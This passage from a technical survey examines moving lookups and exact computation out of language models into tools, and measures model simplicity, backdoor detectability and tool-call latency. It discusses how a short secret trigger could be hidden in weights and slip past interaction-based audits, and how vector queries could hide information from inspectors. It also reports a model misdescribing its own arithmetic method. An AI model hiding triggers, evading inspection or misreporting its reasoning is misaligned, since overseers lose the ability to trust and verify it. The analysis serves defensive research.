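A written query has to describe the missing fact in two short labels, and many facts don't fit that form. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), a successor, removes the written query. To look up a fact, the model produces a marker token. The system takes the network's internal state at that point, a vector (a long list of numbers), and searches for the stored entry with the closest vector. It then inserts that entry's text, which can be any short phrase from the source document.

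For each marked fact, a second model writes a question that the fact answers. Training moves the first model's vector at the marker towards the vector for that question and away from the vectors for other questions. Feldman and colleagues then run the trained model over the corpus once more and store the vector it produces at each fact, together with the fact's text. Wikipedia gives about 240 million entries.

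They compared this design with a standard model and with a rebuilt version of the written-query design, all with 360 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia:

| Test | Standard | Written queries | Vector queries | Vector model, database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 7.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| PopQA | 16.2% | 26.6% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified, difficult facts | 0.3% | 5.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
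| T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| FactScore | 10.0% | 22.9% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

Vector queries also lowered perplexity from the standard model's 14.0 to 10.5. But the two query designs used different databases, and the one for written queries had only about 145 million entries and could store only triplets. To separate the effect of the query format from that of the database, Feldman and colleagues trained a model that writes its queries as ordinary questions. The vector version still did better, so the vectors themselves seem to help.

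A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues point out is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. But that benchmark is meant to measure what models can answer from memory, and the small model was consulting a database of 240 million facts. The result shows how little a model needs to store in its weights to answer such questions, and provides almost no evidence about how the two models compare in general ability.

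The last column of the table again gives mixed evidence on whether the facts are still in the weights. With the database off, the vector model did much worse than the standard model on T-REx but better on FactScore. FactScore measures the share of claims that are true, so the vector model may have scored higher by making vaguer claims.

The vector design gives up a readable query. A text query such as "Napoleon, birth date" shows anyone reading the log what the model was looking up. A vector query is a list of numbers that can reflect everything the model has processed so far, so a reader can understand only the text that came back and the document it came from. This matters most when the model gets an answer wrong. Feldman and colleagues found that most of the web-trained model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from failing to look anything up, and the model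 rarely misused a correct fact. When the wrong entry comes back, the log doesn't show whether the query was wrong or the search matched a good query to the wrong entry.

An inspector could roughly translate a query vector by listing the known questions whose vectors are closest to it. This would miss anything else the vector encodes, so an attacker could hide information there. In these experiments, requiring readable queries lowered scores by at most 20 percentage points on PopQA and not at all on T-REx.

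### Exact and approximate lookup

The database in Houliston and colleagues' experiments uses exact lookup, returning the value if the model writes the query correctly and an error message if it doesn't. Both limited memory designs use approximate retrieval instead. In the written-query version, a small neural network converts the query into a vector, and the system accepts the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6 (identical vectors score 1). A query for "Napoleon Bonaparte, date of birth" can therefore find an entry filed under "Napoleon, birth date", but it can also return an entry about a different Napoleon.

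Approximate retrieval weakens the safety argument because the tool is no longer a purely conventional program. In the written-query version, a second trained network decides which entries count as similar. In the vector version, the language model produces both the queries and the stored vectors, so an inspector has to understand the model to know why the tool returned a particular entry. Toolformer had the same problem because two of its tools were neural networks.

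Deletion is also less reliable with similarity search than with exact lookup. After someone deletes an entry, an exact lookup for it returns an error, but a similarity search returns the closest remaining entry. Unless a similarity threshold rejects that entry, the model receives a wrong fact instead of no fact.

Approximate retrieval is the wrong tool for exact computation. The file check must fail even if 63 of the 64 characters match, and the stored hash of a nearly identical file does not help.

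### What carries over to arithmetic and hashing

In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters either to write calls such as "ADD(23, 35)" or to give the answer directly. Small models with the tool often learned the tasks better than models a hundred times larger without it. But when the training covered one operation after another, both kinds forgot the earlier ones, even though the models with the tool had much less to remember. Mixing old examples back in largely solved this for the models with tools, while the others still struggled.

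The parameter savings are harder to achieve with exact computation. Birthplaces take up space because no rule predicts them, while addition and hashing follow short rules, so removing these tasks from the weights might free very little space. Results that the model has memorised, like the hashes of common numbers that Karpathy mentioned, are an exception. Developers could mark sums and hashes in the training text and exempt the results from the penalty, as Zhao and colleagues did with birth dates. Their experiments covered only facts about entities, so this remains untested.

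None of these studies measured degree, and a model that stores fewer facts does not necessarily have a lower degree. Recognising the name "Thierry de Sienne" at a fixed position in raw text means matching 136 bits, so a model that stores one fact about one such person can have as high a degree as a model that stores 50 million. Moving facts to a database lowers the degree only if almost none remain in the weights, and a model that still scores 38.5% on T-REx without its database retains far more than that.

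Houliston and colleagues' query-writing circuit contains no facts about anyone, yet it recognises a question by matching a stored template exactly. For the words "Where was", that is an equality test on 72 bits. A simpler circuit could distinguish a handful of known templates by a few characters, but it would also respond to other wordings.

An attacker could use the same mechanism as a backdoor, with a secret phrase in place of the template. A 20-character phrase needs only about 80 parameters at 2 bits each, so even the smallest models in these experiments could store it. The training method wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker who controls the training text can leave the phrase unmarked.

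A large database also makes the model harder to test. Forging every possible reply is practical only if the tool returns a few bits, but one lookup in a database of 240 million different entries has 240 million possible replies. For a model of degree 10, testing them all would take about 36 years at a thousand tests a second.

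## Measurements of how simple trained models are

Researchers can estimate how many parts of an input interact in a trained model by hiding some of them and recording how the output changes. In ordinary language models, single words and small groups of words account for much of the variation in output for a typical input, but larger interactions may account for the rest. There is also little evidence so far that models become simpler once they have tools. Designers may therefore still need to build a limit on degree into the architecture, which would be unnecessary if ordinary models already had low degree or if tools made them simpler.

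### Masking words and fitting a polynomial

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. A method that scores each word separately can't show that "never" and "fails" have a different effect together than apart. SPEX replaces some of the words with a mask token, runs the model and records one number, such as a classifier's score for "positive". For a model that writes text, the number measures how strongly the model still predicts its original answer. Each word is either visible or masked, so the number is a function of six bits and has a Fourier expansion. A large coefficient for "never" and "fails" together means that the effect of one depends on the other.

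Six words allow only 64 masks, but a long document allows far too many to try. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and chooses its masks to find those:

1. It picks masks that sort all the possible coefficients into 256 groups and measures the sum of each group. Many groups should contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurement with altered masks. Each alteration flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words the coefficient involves, so the pattern of signs identifies those words.
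3. It decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, because the smaller coefficients in a group can corrupt some of the signs.

With three different groupings, a text of 1,000 words takes about 43,000 runs of the model.

Kang, Butler and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, on 160 film reviews. They also tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of two question-answering sets. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage. For each input, the researchers checked the fitted polynomial on 10,000 random masks.

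| Input | Variation explained by single features | Variation explained by SPEX | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 8–15 words | 84% | 100% | 370 |
| Review, 128–255 words | 63% | 82% | 114 |
| Review, 1,024–2,047 words | 59% | 71% | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 58% | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 48% | 55% | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 87% | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 53% | 63% | 73 |

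The second column roughly measures how much of the variation has degree 1. This share is more than half for the reviews and less than half for DROP, which fits the claim that judgment needs fewer interactions than exact work. The comparison is loose because the reviews and the DROP questions were given to different models.

The longest reviews needed an average of 82 terms, far fewer than they have words. But those terms left 29% of the variation unexplained, and the share was 45% on the longest DROP passages. The unexplained part could be many small effects or interactions too large for SPEX to find.

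### What the fit can miss

Kang, Butler and colleagues report that interactions usually involve fewer than five features, and they set SPEX's decoder accordingly. The decoder is guaranteed to identify an interaction only if the number of features in it plus the number of corrupted signs is at most five. It can tolerate one wrong sign for an interaction of four features, and it has no guarantee for an interaction of six. SPEX uses a refined decoder that sometimes does better, but SPEX's results still can't show that large interactions are rare.

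Short inputs provide better evidence because researchers can fit every term up to a given degree. For HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, all the terms up to degree 4 explained 84% of the variation. Interactions among five or more sentences account for at most about 16%, and some of that may be estimation error. The same check is impractical for a text of 1,000 words, which contains about 41 billion groups of four words.

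SPEX has a more basic problem for finding backdoors, which is that its masks can only remove words from a given review. If a secret phrase isn't in the review, it won't be in any masked version either. SPEX could therefore fit the model's behaviour perfectly on 10,000 ordinary reviews without showing what the model does when the phrase appears.

If the phrase is present, the result depends on how the researcher divides the text. If each word is a separate feature, a four-word trigger stays whole in one random mask in 16, so SPEX has a good chance of finding the interaction. A 20-word trigger stays whole in only about one mask in a million, so SPEX would probably miss it in 43,000 runs. But if the researcher masks whole sentences and the trigger lies within one sentence, its effect has degree 1 and is easy to see. SPEX is therefore more useful for examining a suspicious input, as the defender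 does in the Alignment Research Center's game, than for certifying a model.

In one of the paper's examples, Kang, Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that it had learned the original puzzle too rigidly. The behaviour resembles a four-word trigger, although nobody planted it, and SPEX could find it because all four words were in the input.

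A successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the fact that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from a strong interaction left another strong one more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore fits a set of small decision trees to the masked outputs, since trees build up combinations one feature at a time, and then computes the Fourier terms from the trees. For reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms fitted as well as the full set.

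This shortcut makes hidden behaviour harder to find when it depends on an interaction with no smaller interactions inside it. When Butler and colleagues simulated a function made of ten random five-way interactions of this kind, the trees fitted it poorly. Parity has the same structure, because knowing only some of its bits reveals nothing about the answer. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a backdoor that depended on the parity of five features, even if all five were in the input.

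Butler and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, instead of hiding words. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, interactions between heads affected accuracy much more in the last three layers than in the first three. So even when a few words explain an output well, the calculation behind it may involve many interacting parts. The Llama model is the largest that either paper clearly identifies in its main measurements. For the ProxySPEX question-answering tests, the main text names models of that size, and the appendix names one with 3 billion parameters.

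### Why transformers tend towards insensitive functions

Experiments on strings of bits suggest that some of this simplicity comes from the architecture. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, gave untrained networks random weights and measured how often changing one bit of a 20-bit input changed the output. A random function's output changes about half the time. When transformers' weights were drawn from a wide range, their output usually almost never changed. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, were much more sensitive. With the starting weights that engineers normally use, both types had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was still lower.

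Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both types of model on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the models made no mistakes. Both types learned insensitive functions first and became more sensitive as they fitted more of the labels, but the transformers were still less sensitive at the end.

Transformers can learn an exact rule about a few bits despite their tendency towards low sensitivity. When the correct answer was the parity of four bits out of 40, transformers learned the rule and applied it to new strings, while LSTMs memorised the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Transformers succeeded even when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and in some runs 2,500 correctly labelled examples were enough. A short backdoor trigger is also an exact rule about a few features, so this result suggests that ordinary training may not resist backdoors.

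The evidence from language is weaker. On two sets of film reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently ended up less sensitive than LSTMs.

Hahn and Rofin proved that a one-pass transformer for parity must be brittle, and they explain why. Attention takes weighted averages over the input, so changing one bit out of n typically shifts an average by only about 1/n. The network has to magnify that small shift for it to reverse the answer. It can do so through layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their spread and so magnifies differences greatly when the spread is tiny. But then even a slight change to the weights can change the spread by a large proportion, and the magnification is lost.

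A network that computes a highly sensitive function sits in a sharp minimum, where the error is low but rises steeply if the weights change in almost any direction. Training is more likely to settle in flat minima, where networks compute less sensitive functions. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the parity of 25 bits, the error dropped to zero just as the sharpness jumped. They also trained transformers on part of the data for random 10-bit functions. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and networks that computed them sat in flatter regions.

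The theorem shows that, for weights of a fixed size, the average square of the magnification must grow at least as fast as the function's average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). This bound increases with the input length n for parity, which has sensitivity n, but not for majority, which has average sensitivity of about √n.

The theorem doesn't imply that backdoors are harder to learn, because an equality test on 160 bits almost never succeeds and so has an average sensitivity of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Hahn and Rofin's proof also covers only the limit of very long inputs and networks in which every position can read every other, whereas most current language models let each position read only earlier ones.

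### When simplicity causes mistakes

A tendency towards simple functions can prevent a model from learning the right one. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which each input bit had some chance of being wrong, then tested them on clean strings. This noise weakens complicated terms most. If each bit is wrong with probability p, a term that multiplies k bits keeps only (1 − 2p)ᵏ of its strength, so with 10% noise a single bit keeps 80% and a product of five keeps 33%. The best guess from noisy data is therefore often simpler than the true rule.

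Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random rules, each depending on five to eight bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed to learn the true rule, so they made mistakes on clean strings. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits were exceptions, because for them the true rule is also the best guess from noisy data.

To test whether simplicity itself was responsible, Peters and colleagues built a rule for which a much simpler function was almost equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the simpler function. They learned the true rule only when training included a reward for sensitivity that was neither too weak nor too strong. (The abstract calls this term a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula penalises low sensitivity.) Even with the reward, transformers didn't learn a four-bit majority vote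 with 32% noise, where a simpler function was much more accurate than the true rule.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with plain feed-forward networks on hidden parity rules. The transformers handled noise better but struggled to learn complex rules even with plenty of data, while the feed-forward networks kept improving with more data. The transformers struggled partly because they learned slowly. With a fixed number of training steps, adding examples could make a transformer less accurate even on its training data, and this effect shrank when the number of steps increased with the data. So a transformer that hasn't learned a complex rule may only need more training. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not explain all of the difference.

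Restricting the learned component to simple functions may therefore lead to the same kind of mistake. If a customer's meaning depends on a combination of words and the message contains errors, a simple rule can look almost as good as the right one during training.

### Arithmetic inside the model

Studies of short sums suggest that exact computation may not account for much of a model's complexity, which would weaken the case for removing it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without a tool. One group of internal features estimates the size of the answer. Another works out the last digit from a stored pattern for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them, 95, has the right last digit.

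When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. An inspector therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation to learn whether or how it does arithmetic internally.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had found a similar patchwork in several open models. Individual neurons responded to simple numerical patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and made matching answers more likely. No single neuron computed the sum, but their combined effect usually favoured the right answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

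These mechanisms may have a low degree in terms of the model's own features. The last-digit pattern, for example, is a product of two features, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", so removing it might lower the model's degree very little. Hashing has a very high degree, but a language model can't hash a new file in one pass, so it has no such ability to remove. In both cases, delegation greatly improves what the system can do but doesn't clearly remove a complicated part of the network.

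Connecting a calculator doesn't change the model's weights, so the neurons that respond to numerical patterns stay the same. Training the model to use the calculator does change the weights, but ordinary training doesn't reward losing the ability to add. Neither study compared a model before and after such training, which would show directly whether the model stops using these neurons.

### Skill that remains when the tool is off

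Tests of overall ability suggest that models keep their unaided skills after learning to use a tool. Cheng and colleagues trained two models to use a code interpreter, and both then did somewhat better on the BeyondAIME problems without the interpreter than they had before the training. Keeping these skills is useful in a product, where the interpreter may fail, but it counts against the safety argument, because the learned component can still do much of what the interpreter was supposed to take over.

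These tests don't cover hashing or exact string matching, the abilities that matter most for a trigger. An older test of simple ciphers shows why unaided scores on such tasks are hard to interpret. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the original message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The model seems to have relied partly on guessing plausible text, so a test with ordinary sentences would have overstated its ability to decode.

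Poor results on cryptography tests are weak evidence that a model has no trigger. A model that can't decode an unfamiliar cipher or calculate a hash may still recognise a fixed trigger phrase, which is a much easier task.

Training can be designed to keep knowledge out of the weights, as Zhao and colleagues partly managed with facts. Adding a tool without such training gives the model another way to do a task, but the developer would still need to test whether the old way remains in the weights.

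### Ways to enforce simplicity

The most secure option is an architecture that can't represent high-degree functions. Statisticians use models that add up the effects of single features and pairs of features, for example to predict medical risks from patient records. With yes-or-no features, such a model's score has degree at most 2. Extending this to language is difficult because degrees can multiply from one layer to the next. Even if each layer multiplies at most two values from the layer before, the degree can double with each layer, so a limit of 10 allows only three layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32. The architecture also couldn't use standard attention or layer normalisation, because they divide by quantities that depend on many inputs, which can give even one layer a very high degree. Compiling exact circuits into a network's weights gives it a reliable ability but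 doesn't limit what the network learns in its other weights. No language model of practical size appears to have a fixed low limit on degree.

A penalty during training would be easier to add to existing models. The trainer could estimate how often a small change to the input alters the output and penalise high values, reversing the term that Peters and colleagues used. Much of the existing work instead aims to help networks learn higher-degree functions. For example, Peters and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause that adds a penalty based on a network's Fourier terms in order, according to its title, to overcome neural networks' bias towards low degree. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model with a penalty on high-degree terms. Even if such training worked, the trainer could estimate the penalty only from samples, so a rare trigger would add almost nothing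 to it.

Developers could also remove a specific ability and check that it is gone. For arithmetic, they might switch off the neurons that respond to numerical patterns, retrain the model to use a calculator, and then test it without one. They should also measure how quickly brief retraining restores the skill, because a model can fail a test while its weights still contain most of the ability.

Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, rather than exact computation, from models with billions of parameters. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues examined models from which a leading method had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge.

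## Measurements of delay, cost and lost flexibility in running systems

A conventional program can hash a one-megabyte file in a few milliseconds, so the computation itself adds almost no running time. The delay comes from stopping and restarting the model, which took several seconds per call in the coding agents that researchers measured in 2026. This hardly matters for one file check, but it adds up when a task needs hundreds of calls.

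### What one call costs

Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, model the total time for K tool calls roughly as:

time = 2K·o + φ·(tokens read) + δ·(tokens written) + running time of the tools

Here o is the overhead of passing text out of the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or back into it, which happens twice per call. The other two constants are φ, the time to read one token, and δ, the time to write one.

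The number of tokens read depends on caching. An engine can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed. Without this cache, it must reprocess the whole conversation after every call. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, measured the difference on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Processing a 15,000-token conversation took about 1.3 seconds without the cache and 0.05 seconds with it.

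The most detailed measurements of everyday use come from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*. They collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026, with 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls. The logs record the researchers' own daily work, so other workplaces may differ. The Codex figures give a rough estimate for one hashing call of 100 tokens:

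| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing the call, at the median speed of 61 tokens a second | 1.6 seconds |
| Starting the program and passing messages to and from it | 0.13 seconds (median), 1.1 seconds (mean) |
| Hashing a one-megabyte file | A few thousandths of a second |
| Reading the result and producing the next token | About 3.1 seconds |

The total is about five seconds, of which hashing takes roughly a thousandth. The last row is an estimate, because the logs don't separate reading the result from waiting for the provider's computers.

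The financial cost also comes mainly from the model. In the median step (one run of the model plus any calls it makes), the model reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Anthropic's Opus models, such a step costs about 7 cents, about 6 of them for reusing the earlier conversation. The same hashing call in a conversation of 2,000 tokens would cost about half a cent. A slow tool can raise the cost, because providers start to discard the cached conversation after about five minutes without activity, and the model must then reread everything at about ten times the cached price.

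Even so, delegation is far faster and cheaper than having the model write out the hash computation itself. The earlier estimate for a one-megabyte file was 200 million tokens. A model that writes 47 tokens a second would need about 49 days to produce them, and the output alone would cost $5,000.

Calling a calculator for small sums slows the system, because a model can add 36 and 59 in the same pass that produces the answer. An engineer who cares only about speed and accuracy would leave such sums to the model. But the safety argument for delegation applies to small sums too, so a system built strictly on it would make many calls that an ordinary product avoids.

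### Slow tools cause most of the waiting

In Zhu and colleagues' logs, tools took up about 60% of the time users spent waiting for an answer. A few slow calls account for most of this tool time. With Claude, the 4.9% of calls that lasted over a minute took up 92% of it, while the 70% that finished within a second took up less than 1%. The pattern was milder with Codex, where 3.1% of calls lasted over a minute and took up 61% of tool time.

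The paper's text gives an average of 16.8 seconds per call, but its table of timings lists 16.8 seconds per step and 18.4 seconds per call. Either average is a poor guide to a typical call, because the median call took 0.3 seconds.

Many of the slow calls are probably builds, test suites and experiments. The released logs omit the text of commands to protect privacy, so they don't show how many commands hashed a file or did arithmetic. But hashing a file takes an ordinary computer a minute only if the file is tens of gigabytes. Some slow calls didn't wait for a conventional program. One of Claude's tools asks the user a question and another gives work to a second agent, and both can take minutes.

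Codex's logs separate the time a program runs from the overhead around it. One tool, which mostly waits for an earlier command to finish, accounted for 89% of the running time. The tool that starts commands averaged 0.7 seconds of running time and 1.3 seconds of overhead. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the longest delays came from waiting for a person or an automatic check to approve the command. For short exact computations, speeding up approval and startup would help much more than speeding up the computation itself.

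Bai and colleagues measured how much of the total time tools took on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tools | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Company databases, with a simulated delay of at least 2 seconds | 16% |
| GAIA | Real web search | 19% |
| BrowseComp | Real web search and page browsing | 37% |

The first figure depends on a delay the researchers chose. The other two come from real searches, which vary widely in speed. On BrowseComp the median call took 1.2 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

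None of these benchmarks measured calculators or hashing programs separately, so they provide little evidence about a design that delegates only exact computation, except that it would avoid the slowest tools. Its delay would depend almost entirely on how many times the model has to stop to call a tool. One call that does a thousand sums takes hardly longer than one that does a single sum, while a thousand separate calls at five seconds each take 83 minutes.

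### Guessing the call early

Engineers can hide some of the delay by running a tool before the model has finished generating the call. This technique, speculative tool calling, resembles how a processor starts the likely next instruction early and discards the result if the prediction was wrong.

Bai and colleagues use the model to predict its own call:

1. The model starts reasoning about the task as usual.
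2. After its first token, the system starts a second run of the same model on the same conversation and forces it to write a tool call immediately. The two runs share the cached conversation, so the guess takes only about 0.35 seconds.
3. If the model is at least 90% confident in every token of the tool's name after the opening quotation mark, the system runs the guessed call in the background. Otherwise it tries again later, when the second run can read more of the reasoning.
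4. When the first run writes its real call, the system compares the two. If the name and all the arguments match exactly, the result is already on its way. If not, the system discards the guess and runs the real call.

Early guesses at a tool call are much more likely to get the tool's name right than its arguments. On GAIA, the first guess had the right name 98.3% of the time but the right arguments only 7.6% of the time. Argument accuracy rose to 61% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. The high accuracy for names partly reflects the small choice of tools, since GAIA offered only two and another benchmark, HotpotQA, only one. On tau2-bench, with 30 tools across two subject areas, name accuracy was 74.6%.

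Guessing tool calls in advance saves time overall when the share of calls guessed correctly, multiplied by the waiting time each correct guess saves, exceeds the time spent guessing. On GAIA, the system guessed 37% of calls correctly. With an overhead of 0.35 seconds, each correct guess has to save about one second of waiting. A web search takes long enough for that, but a hash takes only a few milliseconds.

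The measured savings fit this rule. On GAIA, where searches took 4.8 seconds on average, the median time per question fell by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the 95th-percentile time fell by 18%, from 132 to 108 seconds. On HotpotQA, where a Wikipedia search took 0.9 seconds, the corresponding gain was about 6%. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on either benchmark. When the researchers switched off the model's long reasoning, guessing made tau2-bench slower, because the model wrote its real call before the guess was ready.

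Nichols and colleagues use a second, smaller model to make the guesses. They prove that this method can never double the speed. Even an instant, perfect guess only lets the tool run while the main model writes, so the total time falls from the sum of the tool's time and the model's time to the longer of the two, which is at least half the sum. With simulated tool delays of 0.5 to 3 seconds, the method saved 6% to 21% of the time. It worked best when the tool took about as long as the model's writing. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 nano as the guesser, one guess per call saved nearly 10% of the time and cost about 4% more.

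Their other method is more relevant to exact computation because it also avoids stopping the model. The engine stores the guessed call with its result. If the model then writes the same call, the engine inserts the result and the model continues. With 32 agents sharing one server, this raised output by up to 196 tokens a second. However, the method requires changes to the engine, and the researchers found that the experimental software they built on had high overheads when serving several requests at once.

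Both groups limit guessing to calls that change nothing, such as searches and file reads, because the system can't easily undo a mistaken payment or deletion. Hashing calls would also qualify. But guessing makes the log harder to read. In one tau2-bench test, Bai and colleagues' system ran 154 guessed calls that went unused over 155 tasks. An inspector would have to separate these from the calls the model made, and would still need to check them because they also passed information to a tool.

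### When judgment and exact work alternate

Grouping exact steps into one program works only if the model can plan them all in advance. Suppose a user asks an assistant to reconcile 200 entries on a bank statement with a folder of receipts. The model must judge whether "AMZN MKTP" and "Amazon order, desk lamp" refer to the same purchase. A program then compares the amounts, and a mismatch may lead the model to reconsider. If the model calls a calculator after every entry, the calls alone take about 17 minutes.

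The model could avoid much of this by first having a program match all the identical amounts and then judging only the remaining entries. That would be much faster, but two different purchases can cost the same, so the program might make matches that a person would reject.

Current agents seem to work mostly one step at a time. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the average request took 8.8 runs of the model and 10.8 tool calls, with only 1.2 calls per run. Bai and colleagues report that only 15% to 25% of calls on GAIA and SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, could run at the same time as the previous call. The rest presumably needed an earlier result. Removing feedback to restore a bound on degree would therefore disrupt most of this work.

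Fixed tools also can't adapt when a task differs from what their designers expected. The file check returns "no match" whether the file is corrupt or only its line endings have changed. A person could quickly write a comparison that ignores line endings, but a model with only a hashing tool can't.

A code interpreter solves this problem because the model can write the comparison itself. Claude Code and Codex offered dozens of tools, but the most popular with developers in both was the one that runs arbitrary commands, which suggests how much this flexibility matters. Replacing the interpreter with a short list of fixed tools makes the log easier to understand, but the system can no longer handle exact tasks that its designers didn't foresee.

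### Needless and missed calls

An unnecessary tool call usually adds a few seconds of delay and a few cents in fees. Skipping a needed call can be worse, because the model then does the exact computation itself and may get it wrong without any sign of an error.

There is little direct evidence on either error. Bai and colleagues examined 11 turns on tau2-bench in which the model chose not to call a tool. When they forced it to write a call, nine of the 11 calls were ones it should have made. This suggests the model was too reluctant to call tools, but the sample is tiny and they don't report how many of its other decisions not to call a tool were correct.

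Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, tested for unneeded tool calls as well as missed ones. They asked a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters whether each of 60 messages called for a story-writing tool. It chose the tool for all 30 story requests, but also for four of the 30 other messages. Those four asked for a haiku, a limerick, the history of the Eiffel Tower and information about a story the user had already read. A version with 4 billion parameters made no mistakes. But story requests are easy to recognise, and the test doesn't show whether a model notices that it needs a calculator halfway through an argument.

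Sun and colleagues, cited by Bai and colleagues, report that a weighted sum of a model's internal values before it starts writing can indicate whether a task needs a tool. This score would have degree 1 in those values, which fits the claim that judgment needs few interactions. Its degree in the original text may be much higher, though.

### Compiling the calculator into the model

Designers could avoid the delay of a tool call by building the calculator into the network. In Sah (2026), *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a compiler calculates the weights of an arithmetic circuit without training examples and adds them to a finished model. The model then produces the answer in its ordinary forward passes, without pausing or using outside software, and can continue the sentence afterwards.

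The circuit needs space that the rest of the network doesn't use, so the compiler lengthens the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In IBM's Granite 4.2, a model with about 3 billion parameters, the list grows from 2,560 numbers to 3,700. Each layer rescales the whole list by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, which is the main difficulty, so the circuit carries a known reference value beside each quantity. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so the circuit can recover the quantity from their ratio. Later layers combine the digits and raise the scores of the tokens that spell the answer.

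Sah tested Granite and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 1,200 problems that used addition, subtraction or multiplication on whole numbers of up to six digits:

| Method | Granite 4.2 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Model with compiled circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Outside program that recognises the sum and runs Python | 100% | Not reported |

Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples scored much lower than the circuit, at 42.2% for Granite and 61.7% for Qwen. In a separate test of 50 sums, each in the middle of a sentence, the compiled versions succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. They also did about as well as the original models on tests of reasoning and long texts.

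The simplest competitor, an outside program, was still the most accurate on Granite. It recognises a sum by its form and calculates it in Python, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to call a tool. Neither this kind of program nor the compiled circuit can extract a sum from a word problem. The main circuit doesn't divide, multiplies only when the numbers are short enough, and ignores some unusual notation such as "888+-25=".

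In its most compact form, the circuit also raised Granite's memory use by 16% and Qwen's by 34%. Reading a 2,048-token prompt took 36% longer on Granite and 49% longer on Qwen. A tool call takes longer when it happens, but it adds no delay on prompts that contain no arithmetic.

Building the calculator into the model doesn't remove every interface problem either. An early Granite version wrote its answers one digit at a time, while the original model used groups of up to three digits. Its score on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 68% to 37%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but the rest of the model misread the digits or the text around them.

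Chawla and Dhiman trained a small story generator with restricted whole-number arithmetic and compiled it into the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In their tests, which included runs of 300 characters, the compiled generator matched the separate version exactly. It needs one pass of the combined model per character, whereas an earlier project that compiled a general processor into a model needed about 25,000. But the combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, roughly 11 times the size of the original model at 16 bits per parameter. They did not compare its speed or cost with running the story generator as a separate program.

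Here, "exact" means only that the circuit faithfully copies a trained network, so any hidden behaviour in the story generator would survive compilation. An inspector can understand Sah's calculator much better, because its weights follow from a known design and the compiler can reproduce them.

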